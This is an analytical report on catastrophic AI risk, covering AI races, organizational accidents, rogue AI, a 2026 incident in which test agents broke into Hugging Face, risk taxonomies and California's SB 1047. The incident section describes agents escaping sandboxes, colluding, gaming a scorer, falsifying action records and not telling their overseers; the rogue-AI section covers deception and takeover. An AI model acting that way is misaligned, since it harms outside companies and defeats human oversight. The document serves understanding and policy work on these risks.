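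Speed makes this worse because an AI system can react faster than a human commander, which gives each side a reason to take people out of the decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have fired back. In the stock market crash of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of value within minutes. The market recovered quickly, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a "flash war" between automated militaries could be over before anyone understood how it began.

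*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the argument that if a rival is going to race anyway, it's better to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The paper argues that AGI brings several independent risks of catastrophe, and that a country that builds a well-behaved AGI first has dealt with only some of them. For instance, whoever controls the system could still use it to dominate the world, and a danger avoided this year could return later with different leaders or technology. A country's decision to race also makes its rival more likely to race. So the racers may overestimate both the benefits of winning and the harm of coming second.

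Companies face a milder version of the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples. Ford was losing sales to foreign cars and planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in 25 months, and the car could catch fire when hit from behind. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two of these aircraft crashed within months of each other, killing 346 people. A careful AI company would fall behind a careless one and might then lose its customers.

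The Center for AI Safety expects competition to lead companies to turn over more and more of the economy to AI. A company that refuses to replace its workers will lose to one that does, just as hand weavers lost to machines. People may then forget how to do the work themselves and come to depend on systems they no longer understand. AI research is the most important case. If an AI could do that research as well as the best humans, a company could run 10,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed and perhaps make decades of progress in months. The first company to do this could leave its rivals far behind, so companies would be under the most pressure to hurry when mistakes would be most dangerous.

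### The evolutionary argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), published in March 2023, three months before the overview, argued that races like these are part of an evolutionary process, and the overview repeats the argument. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only variation between individuals, some way for them to pass on their characteristics, and differences in how fast the variants spread. These conditions don't require living things, and AI systems seem to meet all three. Developers build many different systems, they base new models on successful old ones, and some systems spread more widely than others.

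Hendrycks then argues that selection usually favours selfishness. An AI that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may make more money and be copied more often. Companies that care about safety can't simply choose the less selfish system. Hendrycks and colleagues point to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and adopted a for-profit structure when it needed money, and to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to focus on safety and later decided that they had to sell products too. They conclude that the AIs themselves would win the race.

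In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the most careful objection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, pass on their characteristics, and some have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, with nobody choosing who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

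This objection is right, and the argument seems to take another unsupported step of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues define selfish traits as those that expand an AI's influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that does somebody's job more cheaply is selfish, even if it has no concept of humans. Companies will certainly select for that. But it doesn't follow that they will select for systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, the traits that would make a takeover possible.

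Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators enforce strict standards. Hendrycks and colleagues use Boeing to argue that competition can also make a technology less safe. Both are right about their examples. Boeing's design flaw killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing fixed it. An industry can learn this way as long as its accidents are visible and small enough to survive, but it's uncertain whether the worst AI accidents would meet either condition.

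A group of biologists and AI researchers has since taken a position between the two. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They think current methods are moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario. Many companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can copy and modify them. A company may select for obedience, but people who use its model afterwards may select for attention-grabbing content or the ability to get past filters. Breeding AI also differs from breeding cows for milk, because AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control cows.

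Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. If some of them want addictive or malicious AI, he argued, the harm comes from their intentions, much as tobacco companies deliberately made cigarettes more addictive. He added that decades of selecting chess programs for skill have not made them harder to control. The tobacco comparison is fair, but Boudry concedes a lot by making it, because if competition led companies to sell harmful AI on purpose, a government would need to act whether or not a biologist would call the process Darwinian. The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose chess moves and so has nothing to gain from escaping control.

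The more important disagreement is about whether the breeders can see what they are breeding. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI could hide its selfishness to pass its tests. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it should prove. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can judge a complicated AI system only by how it behaves, and that no amount of ordinary testing will reliably reveal a catastrophic but very rare failure, even if the AI isn't hiding anything.

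Boudry's essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, treats companies' retraining of misbehaving models as domestication working as it should. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. This behaviour didn't evolve through a long line of competing AIs, so it doesn't directly support Hendrycks's argument. But neither company wanted it, so developers evidently don't always get the behaviour they select for.

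All of these writers agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers, though they admit that evolution had not produced these abilities. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and doubts that it would end the world. Müller and colleagues want to prevent that contest altogether through central human control over AI reproduction, which they think must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Nobody could have such control over models that anyone can download, so their remedy would also concentrate power.

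The evolutionary argument seems to be the weakest part of the case about AI races. The case holds without it, because customers reward capable systems more reliably than safe ones and a company that slows down falls behind its competitors.

### Slowing a race down

Regulation is the obvious remedy because it holds every company to the same standard, so a company loses less by being careful. Hendrycks and colleagues want regulators to act before a disaster and to have their own expert staff, so that they don't rely on the companies they regulate. They also say the rules should favour companies with better safety rather than those with more money and better lawyers. This partly addresses the worry about regulatory capture, although the principle is much harder to write into law than to state.

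"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends keeping humans in charge of important decisions, above all the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and using AI to make cyberattacks less likely to succeed. It also suggests agreements between countries, ranging from informal ones to treaties, preferably with a way to check that everyone complies. Its most ambitious suggestion is public control of general-purpose AI. Several countries could develop advanced AI together in a single project, as European countries do particle physics at CERN. Having only one project would end the race, but it would also put the most powerful technology in the world into one organization, and the paper's chapter on malicious use warns against that kind of concentration of power.

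Events in 2026 have borne out much of what they wrote about companies. In February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this the removal of "a core safety commitment". In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, he said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Giving up that money is a good reason to think him sincere, though he is only one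 employee.

A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but not to slowing down alone, which is what one would expect from a company in a race. Sam Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. These statements are also convenient, because a company that says it can't stop by itself has an excuse to continue.

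The companies did sometimes slow down on their own. After the summer's break-outs, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore went too far in 2023 when they wrote that the safety values of people at such companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". But OpenAI slowed down only after its agents had attacked another company, and none of its competitors had agreed to wait for it.

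## The four sources of risk, part two: organizational accidents and rogue AIs

Even without malicious use or an AI race, a well-meaning company could cause a catastrophe by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues call this organizational risk, and most of their evidence for it comes from industries much older than AI.

### Accidents without a villain or a race

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board. NASA had some of the best engineers in the world, nobody had sabotaged the shuttle, and the space race with the Soviet Union was largely over. Three months later, a badly prepared night crew at Chernobyl mishandled a safety test and the reactor exploded. The plant was a state project with no foreign competitor.

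Both organizations were under pressure, though. Hendrycks and colleagues write that NASA had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety. On balance, this supports their argument. If an organization can rush itself into a disaster, a treaty that ended the AI race would not remove the risk, because every company would still have its own deadlines.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems will have accidents however careful their operators are, because the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A maintenance tag, which few safety reviews would have listed as a danger, was hanging over some indicator lights and helped keep the operators from noticing that an important valve was closed.

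AI looks worse than nuclear power by this standard. Engineers understand how a reactor works and test its components to extremes, but AI developers often can't explain why their systems behave as they do. Systems sometimes gain abilities that nobody trained them for, and flaws can stay hidden for years. For example, researchers found a weakness in KataGo, a very strong Go program, that let amateurs beat it consistently. Many people had thought AI had mastered Go after another program beat one of the best human players in 2016.

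Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text, and while cleaning up the code they reversed the sign of the reward. The training then encouraged what it should have discouraged, and overnight the system learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

This did little harm, and the step from accident to catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument. Chernobyl contaminated large parts of Europe, but it didn't threaten humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an AI system is easy to copy, so a company that leaks a dangerous one will probably never get it back. But a leaked model does nothing until somebody runs it, and it then causes a catastrophe only if a malicious person uses it or it acts dangerously by itself. Organizational risk therefore seems to work mostly by making the other sources worse.

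### Safety culture and layers of defence

Some organizations, such as air traffic control services and aircraft carrier crews, run dangerous systems for years without a catastrophe. Researchers call them high reliability organizations. Their staff study near misses, report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and treat safety as one of their goals, not a limit on their work. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to copy these habits, which together make up a safety culture, and to adopt the security mindset used in computer security, where people ask how an attacker would make a system fail.

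They admit that this won't be enough for AI. Perrow was more pessimistic and argued for giving up nuclear power. If he was right about systems of this kind, even a very careful company should not build some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues take a middle position, that companies should expect accidents and concentrate on stopping them from spreading.

The main way to do that is the Swiss cheese model. Every safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, but a stack of slices will stop most things if the holes are in different places. Suppose three safeguards each miss one accident in ten. If they fail independently, only one accident in a thousand will get past all three. If they all fail for the same reason, one in ten will get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether one mistake can defeat several of them.

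A company can also mislead others, or itself, about how safe it is, which Hendrycks and colleagues call safetywashing. It might advertise its commitment to safety while employing very few people who work on it, or describe research that makes its models more capable as safety research. For example, training a model to please its users makes it less abusive, but users also like clever assistants, so the same training makes it better at planning and writing code. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore measure both safety and general capability, and count only improvements in safety relative to capability. CAIS uses a similar rule for its own research. In November 2026, CAIS made a related charge against Anthropic.

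Their main suggestions for companies are these:

- Outside experts should attack a company's systems to find their dangers, a practice known as red-teaming, and the results should inform decisions about release.
- A company should present evidence that its plans are safe before it starts training a model, as well as before it deploys one.
- A chief risk officer should review decisions to train or release a model, and an internal audit team should report directly to the board.
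- Information security should match the value of what a company could lose. It may eventually have to be as good as that of the best government agencies, since states may try to steal the models.
- At least 30% of a company's research scientists should work on reducing risk. In 2023 only about 2% of papers at the top machine-learning conferences were relevant to safety.

Asking for evidence before training is the most demanding of these, because a company would have to predict the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet, and Hendrycks and colleagues say such abilities are hard to predict. But a rule that covered only release wouldn't cover what a model does inside the company. The 30% quota is easy to check but also easy to evade, because a company could give some of its researchers new job titles.

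### How an AI system could go rogue

A rogue AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people cannot readily correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe four ways an AI could go rogue, though they admit that this part of their paper is more speculative than the rest.

In proxy gaming, an AI system earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. This can happen because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it could have by racing properly. More capable systems will find more loopholes, and exploiting them can do more damage when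 the systems have more power.

Goal drift is when a system's goals change after its developers set them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen through "intrinsification", where something useful for reaching a goal becomes a goal itself. They give the example of people who first want money for what it buys and end up wanting it even when they have nothing to spend it on. Similarly, an AI that repeatedly found some condition associated with its reward might come to seek that condition for its own sake. Groups of AI systems could also drift by imitating one another. Hendrycks and colleagues give no example of an AI doing any of this, and call goal drift the most speculative topic in their paper.

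An AI might seek power only because power helps it achieve some other goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so even this goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Money, computers and access to other systems are also useful for almost any goal. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that imperfectly controlled agents are easier to build than perfectly controlled ones. If some of those agents then seek power over humans, people could lose control. Each step is plausible, but the last one needs the most evidence. In 2023, the best evidence Hendrycks and colleagues had was a game of hide-and-seek in which agents learned to build shelters without any direct reward for building them.

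Deception would make the other three harder to notice. Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less pollution during laboratory tests than on the road. An AI could likewise learn to behave well during tests, then act differently once people are no longer watching or can no longer stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a treacherous turn. They also mention a robot that learned to hold its hand between a ball and a camera so that it appeared to be gripping the ball. This example is weaker than it seems, because the robot may have just repeated whatever earned a reward, without knowing that anyone was watching.

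The loss of control could also be peaceful, through the gradual handover of work to AI that competition encourages.

Hendrycks and colleagues want more research on making models honest, understanding what happens inside them, removing hidden abilities, and keeping AI overseers from being fooled. Until that research succeeds, they want companies to keep AI out of the riskiest uses, such as pursuing an open-ended goal like making as much money as possible, or running infrastructure too important to shut down.

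The paper also recommends making cloud computing companies legally liable for rogue systems on their machines, which would give the companies a reason to look for them. It also calls for the United States, China, Britain and other countries to build a shared off-switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world. Governments and cloud companies would need to know who is running which systems, and that knowledge would be useful against other dangers too. Countries would find it very difficult to agree on who may press the switch, and the paper doesn't explain how they would do so.

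### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, work at its offices for six days. The researchers' report is the best public evidence so far on how the last two sources of risk work in practice.

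The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed came from this group. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI found that they had downloaded four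 private collections of code.

The findings about OpenAI's own conduct are the clearest evidence of organizational risk in the case. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software. It repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

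This pattern resembles the accidents Perrow described. Various people saw parts of the problem, but nobody put the parts together. The layers of defence also shared a weakness, because the service that supplied software became the agents' message board and their route to the internet. OpenAI now says in its technical report that security controls must be independent of one another. An international off-switch would have been useless for most of this time, because the people authorized to use it would not have known that anything was wrong.

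The agents' behaviour is a clear case of proxy gaming, but the two investigations explain it differently. OpenAI says a main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly interested in the program that scored the test. Many had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. This better explains why agents kept going for days after they had the answers, and OpenAI describes the same reasoning elsewhere in its account. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents had found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

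OpenAI also found that this sort of cheating had become more common during an earlier training run for the main model, which had reinforced it. OpenAI compares the incident to the boat that never finished its race.

Some agents also showed something like goal drift. They stopped working on their own tasks and started gathering whatever might help the group, and one noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Hendrycks and colleagues had imagined groups of agents acquiring goals from one another, but they expected it to happen gradually across society, whereas here it happened in a few days through a message board.

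The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. The agents collected passwords and access because these were useful for many purposes, as the theory predicts. But some of them ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes a message telling one agent that its sacrifice could "save hundreds". Russell's coffee robot would avoid being shut down, though ending a run might make sense if the group's success had become the goal.

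Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some false entries. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Many recognized that hacking a real company was outside their task, yet according to Axios only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did. A company therefore can't rely on its agents to report one another.

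The case provides much less evidence about malicious use and AI races. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack shows only what a criminal might do with similar agents, a possibility that OpenAI's technical report raises. Competition may have made OpenAI quicker to resume its tests, but there is no direct evidence of this. The outside researchers couldn't have found any, because OpenAI limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour and mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they took no payment, and they say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports another limitation. Wijk said that the AI tools his team used to analyse the records were "very credulous" about the agents' explanations.

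Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* attributes the incident to a failure of safeguards during research and sees no sign that rogue agents are about to take over. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly an ordinary one. Engadget is right that this was a test with weak protections, but the safeguards failed because agents were trying to get past them, so better safeguards would address only part of the problem. The incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had already documented 44 incidents, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

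The original definition of this source now looks too narrow in one respect. The 2023 paper introduced rogue AI as the difficulty of controlling agents "far more intelligent than humans". Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, refers instead to systems that may outperform humans in many tasks, a description that fits the July agents much better. They were very good at hacking and extremely persistent, but they also misunderstood their own test and got in one another's way.

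### How the sources feed one another

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a chain of events that runs through three of the four sources. A company racing its rivals cuts spending on information security, and one of its models leaks as a result. A copy reaches someone who wants to cause mass harm but could never have built such a model, and that person uses it in an attack. An investigator could reasonably blame the race, the company's carelessness or the attacker.

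Another of their chains of events ends with a rogue AI. A company that is in a hurry and understands safety poorly does what it thinks is safety research, but the work makes its models more capable. The models then improve faster than anyone learns to control them. Rivals speed up in response, and eventually somebody releases a powerful system that people can't control. If militaries have given AI systems control of weapons by then, the result will be deadlier.

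OpenAI's report suggests a link that the paper doesn't describe. The main model in the attack went through part of its training while agents were using the first message board and getting onto the internet. So the company's slow response may have helped teach the agents how to misbehave, as well as letting them do so in July.

These connections make the classification somewhat less tidy, since one event can have several causes. They also give governments more places to intervene, because breaking any link would stop the first chain. It's probably easier to make a company guard its models than to end a race or find every person who might want to attack.

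### Other ways to sort the risks

*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts large-scale harms by who is accountable for them. Its categories are harm for which no particular group is responsible, AI that has a bigger effect than its makers expected, AI that turns out worse than its makers hoped, harm that the makers knowingly allow, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon by criminals or states. The Hugging Face attack would mostly count as a bigger effect than expected, since the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Sorting harms this way helps in deciding who should pay, because it focuses on what OpenAI's staff knew in June. It is less useful for engineers, because a simple bug and an agent with its own aims can fall into the same category.

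The MIT AI Risk Repository, first released in 2024, collects hundreds of risks from other people's lists and sorts them by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The seven subject areas include discrimination, misinformation and the safety of AI systems themselves. The repository would classify the July attack as an intentional act by an AI before deployment. The CAIS list doesn't separate risks before deployment from those after it, although the difference matters a great deal for laws that apply only to products on the market. But the repository is a catalogue, and it covers small harms as well as catastrophic ones.

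The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, so this group covers much of what CAIS divides between organizational accidents and rogue AIs. The report treats competition mainly as something that makes every risk harder to manage. This is arguably more accurate, since a race causes harm only when it leads to an accident, an attack or a war. But CAIS's separate headings for races and organizations have a practical advantage, because they help legislators see that market rules and company management need fixing, as well as the technology.

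### Breadth or priority

Hendrycks and colleagues make more than 20 suggestions, from ultraviolet lamps to an international off-switch, but don't rank them. A government that tried to follow all of them might carry them all out badly.

Some researchers think rogue AI clearly belongs at the top of the four risks. Paul Christiano helped invent the method that trains chatbots from human feedback, used to lead safety work at the American government's AI centre, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In public lectures after the Hugging Face attack, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for better odds, but expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He stressed that these numbers are subjective opinions and that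 nobody has a model that produces them.

Christiano thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted complete control. These are very large differences, and nothing in the two reports shows that agents were about to develop either trait. But the attack makes the earlier stages of a takeover harder to dismiss, because agents have now escaped, cooperated and gained access without being told to. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Anyone who shares Christiano's estimate should want most of the money and effort to go into keeping control of AI systems.

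Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a defence has to cover every route to catastrophe. An AI could cause one without seeking power, since a terrorist could use an obedient AI, and people might hand over control voluntarily. They say work on existential risk has traditionally focused on narrow measures, such as technical research on controlling AI, and should now include broader ones. They also worry that societies which ignore smaller harms will get used to them and drift towards larger ones.

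Whether this reply succeeds depends on the size of each risk. Suppose that the four sources are independent and that each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total chance of about 34%. Halving the risk from rogue AI lowers the total only to about 31%, while eliminating the other three lowers it to 10%. Now suppose that rogue AI has a 40% chance and the others 2% each, for a total of about 44%. Halving the risk from rogue AI then lowers the total to about 25%, while eliminating the other three lowers it only to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that people can agree that all four sources matter and still disagree about what to do first. The CAIS paper gives no probabilities, so it can't settle that disagreement.

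The links between the sources are a better argument for breadth than the number of routes. Because the sources are linked, some measures work against several dangers at once, and a government can support these without first deciding whether Christiano is right. Strong information security, for example, would hinder a foreign spy, a careless employee and an AI system trying to copy itself to another computer.

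## SB 1047, the California bill the Action Fund co-sponsored

In 2023 CAIS suggested that AI companies test their models, bring in outside auditors and guard against theft. A year later the Action Fund and two other groups co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required these measures. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Weaker versions of some of its rules have since become law.

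### The sponsors and the senator

The Action Fund and its co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, helped write the bill and ran the public campaign for it. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, was one of their main spokesmen. A campaign page, *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation*, asked readers to get their friends to write to the governor and to draft their friends' letters for them. Anyone who wanted to hold a letter-writing event could email an address at safe.ai, CAIS's domain.

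Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. His office negotiated with companies and committees, and he decided which amendments to accept. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he said the bill was about "incredibly large and powerful models" that, as far as anyone knew, did not exist yet.

CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction also helped the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted the statement in full as part of the case for acting and named Sam Altman among the signatories. Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed the bill in August 2024.

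### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model was covered if training it both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations, but the $100 million could rise only with inflation. According to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations.

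Suppose a company rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 139 million chip-hours, which cost $278 million. The bill covers this model because it exceeds both thresholds. A few years later, another company trains a model with the same number of operations on chips that do four times as much work for the same rent. It pays about $69 million, so the bill doesn't cover its model. The second model will probably be more capable, because training methods improve.

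The committee wrote that if training at this scale became cheaper and such models proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself.

The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and spent over $10 million doing so, became the developer of a new covered model. A start-up that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer.

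### What the bill required

All the duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The bill listed three kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from an AI system that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence

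It also included other harms of comparable severity. The first two kinds mostly involve malicious use, and the third is close to rogue AI. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The main duties answered different sources of risk:

- Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and make senior staff responsible for following it. The protocol had to explain how the company would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had complied. This mainly answers organizational risks, since a company that has published its rules can't quietly relax them before a deadline.
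- The developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by well-funded hackers such as those who work for governments. This answers malicious use, and it would also make it harder for a rival state to catch up by stealing.
- The developer had to be able to stop the training promptly, along with every copy of the model under its control. This is the clearest answer to rogue AI in the bill.
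- Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rule applied to using the model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it would have covered a model that a company kept to itself to speed up its research. This answers both malicious use and rogue AI.
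- From 2026, an outside auditor had to check every year that the developer was complying. This requirement was behind the complaint about Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan.
- The developer had to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it. Incidents included the theft or "escape" of a model's weights, a failure of important controls and a model acting on its own initiative, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.
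- Employees could tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations or serious dangers, and their employer could not stop them or punish them for it. Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers all answer organizational risks, where the usual problem is that some people know about a danger and the people in charge do not.
- Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, ask about the purpose, and be able to shut the customer's work down. A cluster of the minimum size, 10²⁰ operations a second, could do 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed. These checks answer malicious use, and they might also catch a rogue AI renting servers under a false name.

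The bill would have done the least about AI races. It would have held the biggest companies to a common minimum, so none could get ahead by skipping safety tests altogether. Courts could also have compared a company's protocol with its competitors' protocols, which would have given each company a reason not to have the worst one. But the bill would not have slowed down companies that met the minimum, and a California law could do very little about competition between countries.

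The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For the first model in the example above, those limits are about $28 million and $83 million. A court could also award damages or order a company to stop what it was doing. The bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. CAIS had asked for nearly the same rule in its June 2023 policy list.

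### The amendments of August 2024

The bill changed most in the Assembly. In June, the privacy committee removed an exemption for developers who could certify that a model would be harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers had to make this judgement before training the model, but would need to train it to find out whether it was harmless.

The larger negotiation came in August. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its most important request was that the state should not be able to enforce the safety rules before any harm had happened, as the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) explained. Wiener partly agreed. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes for the Action Fund:

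- The Attorney General could no longer seek fines for a violation that had caused neither harm nor an imminent threat.
- The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, because critics worried about the overhead. An existing agency took over its main tasks under a board that grew from five members to nine.
- Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, which asks what a sensible person would have done in the same position.
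- Executives no longer faced a charge of perjury for false statements about compliance.
- The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was new, and no agency could lower it. It was meant to protect people who build on open models.
- Start-ups and larger companies had complained about a rule that made AI developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices, and Wiener dropped it.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Companies would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, rather than only send them to the regulator. The rules for auditors became binding, and an auditor who knowingly lied could face a fine.

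The sponsors also kept the provision that mattered most for catastrophic risk, which let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a company before any harm occurred if the state could show a threat of irreparable injury. Fines after a catastrophe would not have been enough, because no company could pay for the damage.

Giving up the early fines was still a significant concession. A company with a careless protocol could expect no penalty until the danger became imminent, which could be far too late for a new pathogen. The state would have depended heavily on auditors and whistleblowers to tell it when to go to court.

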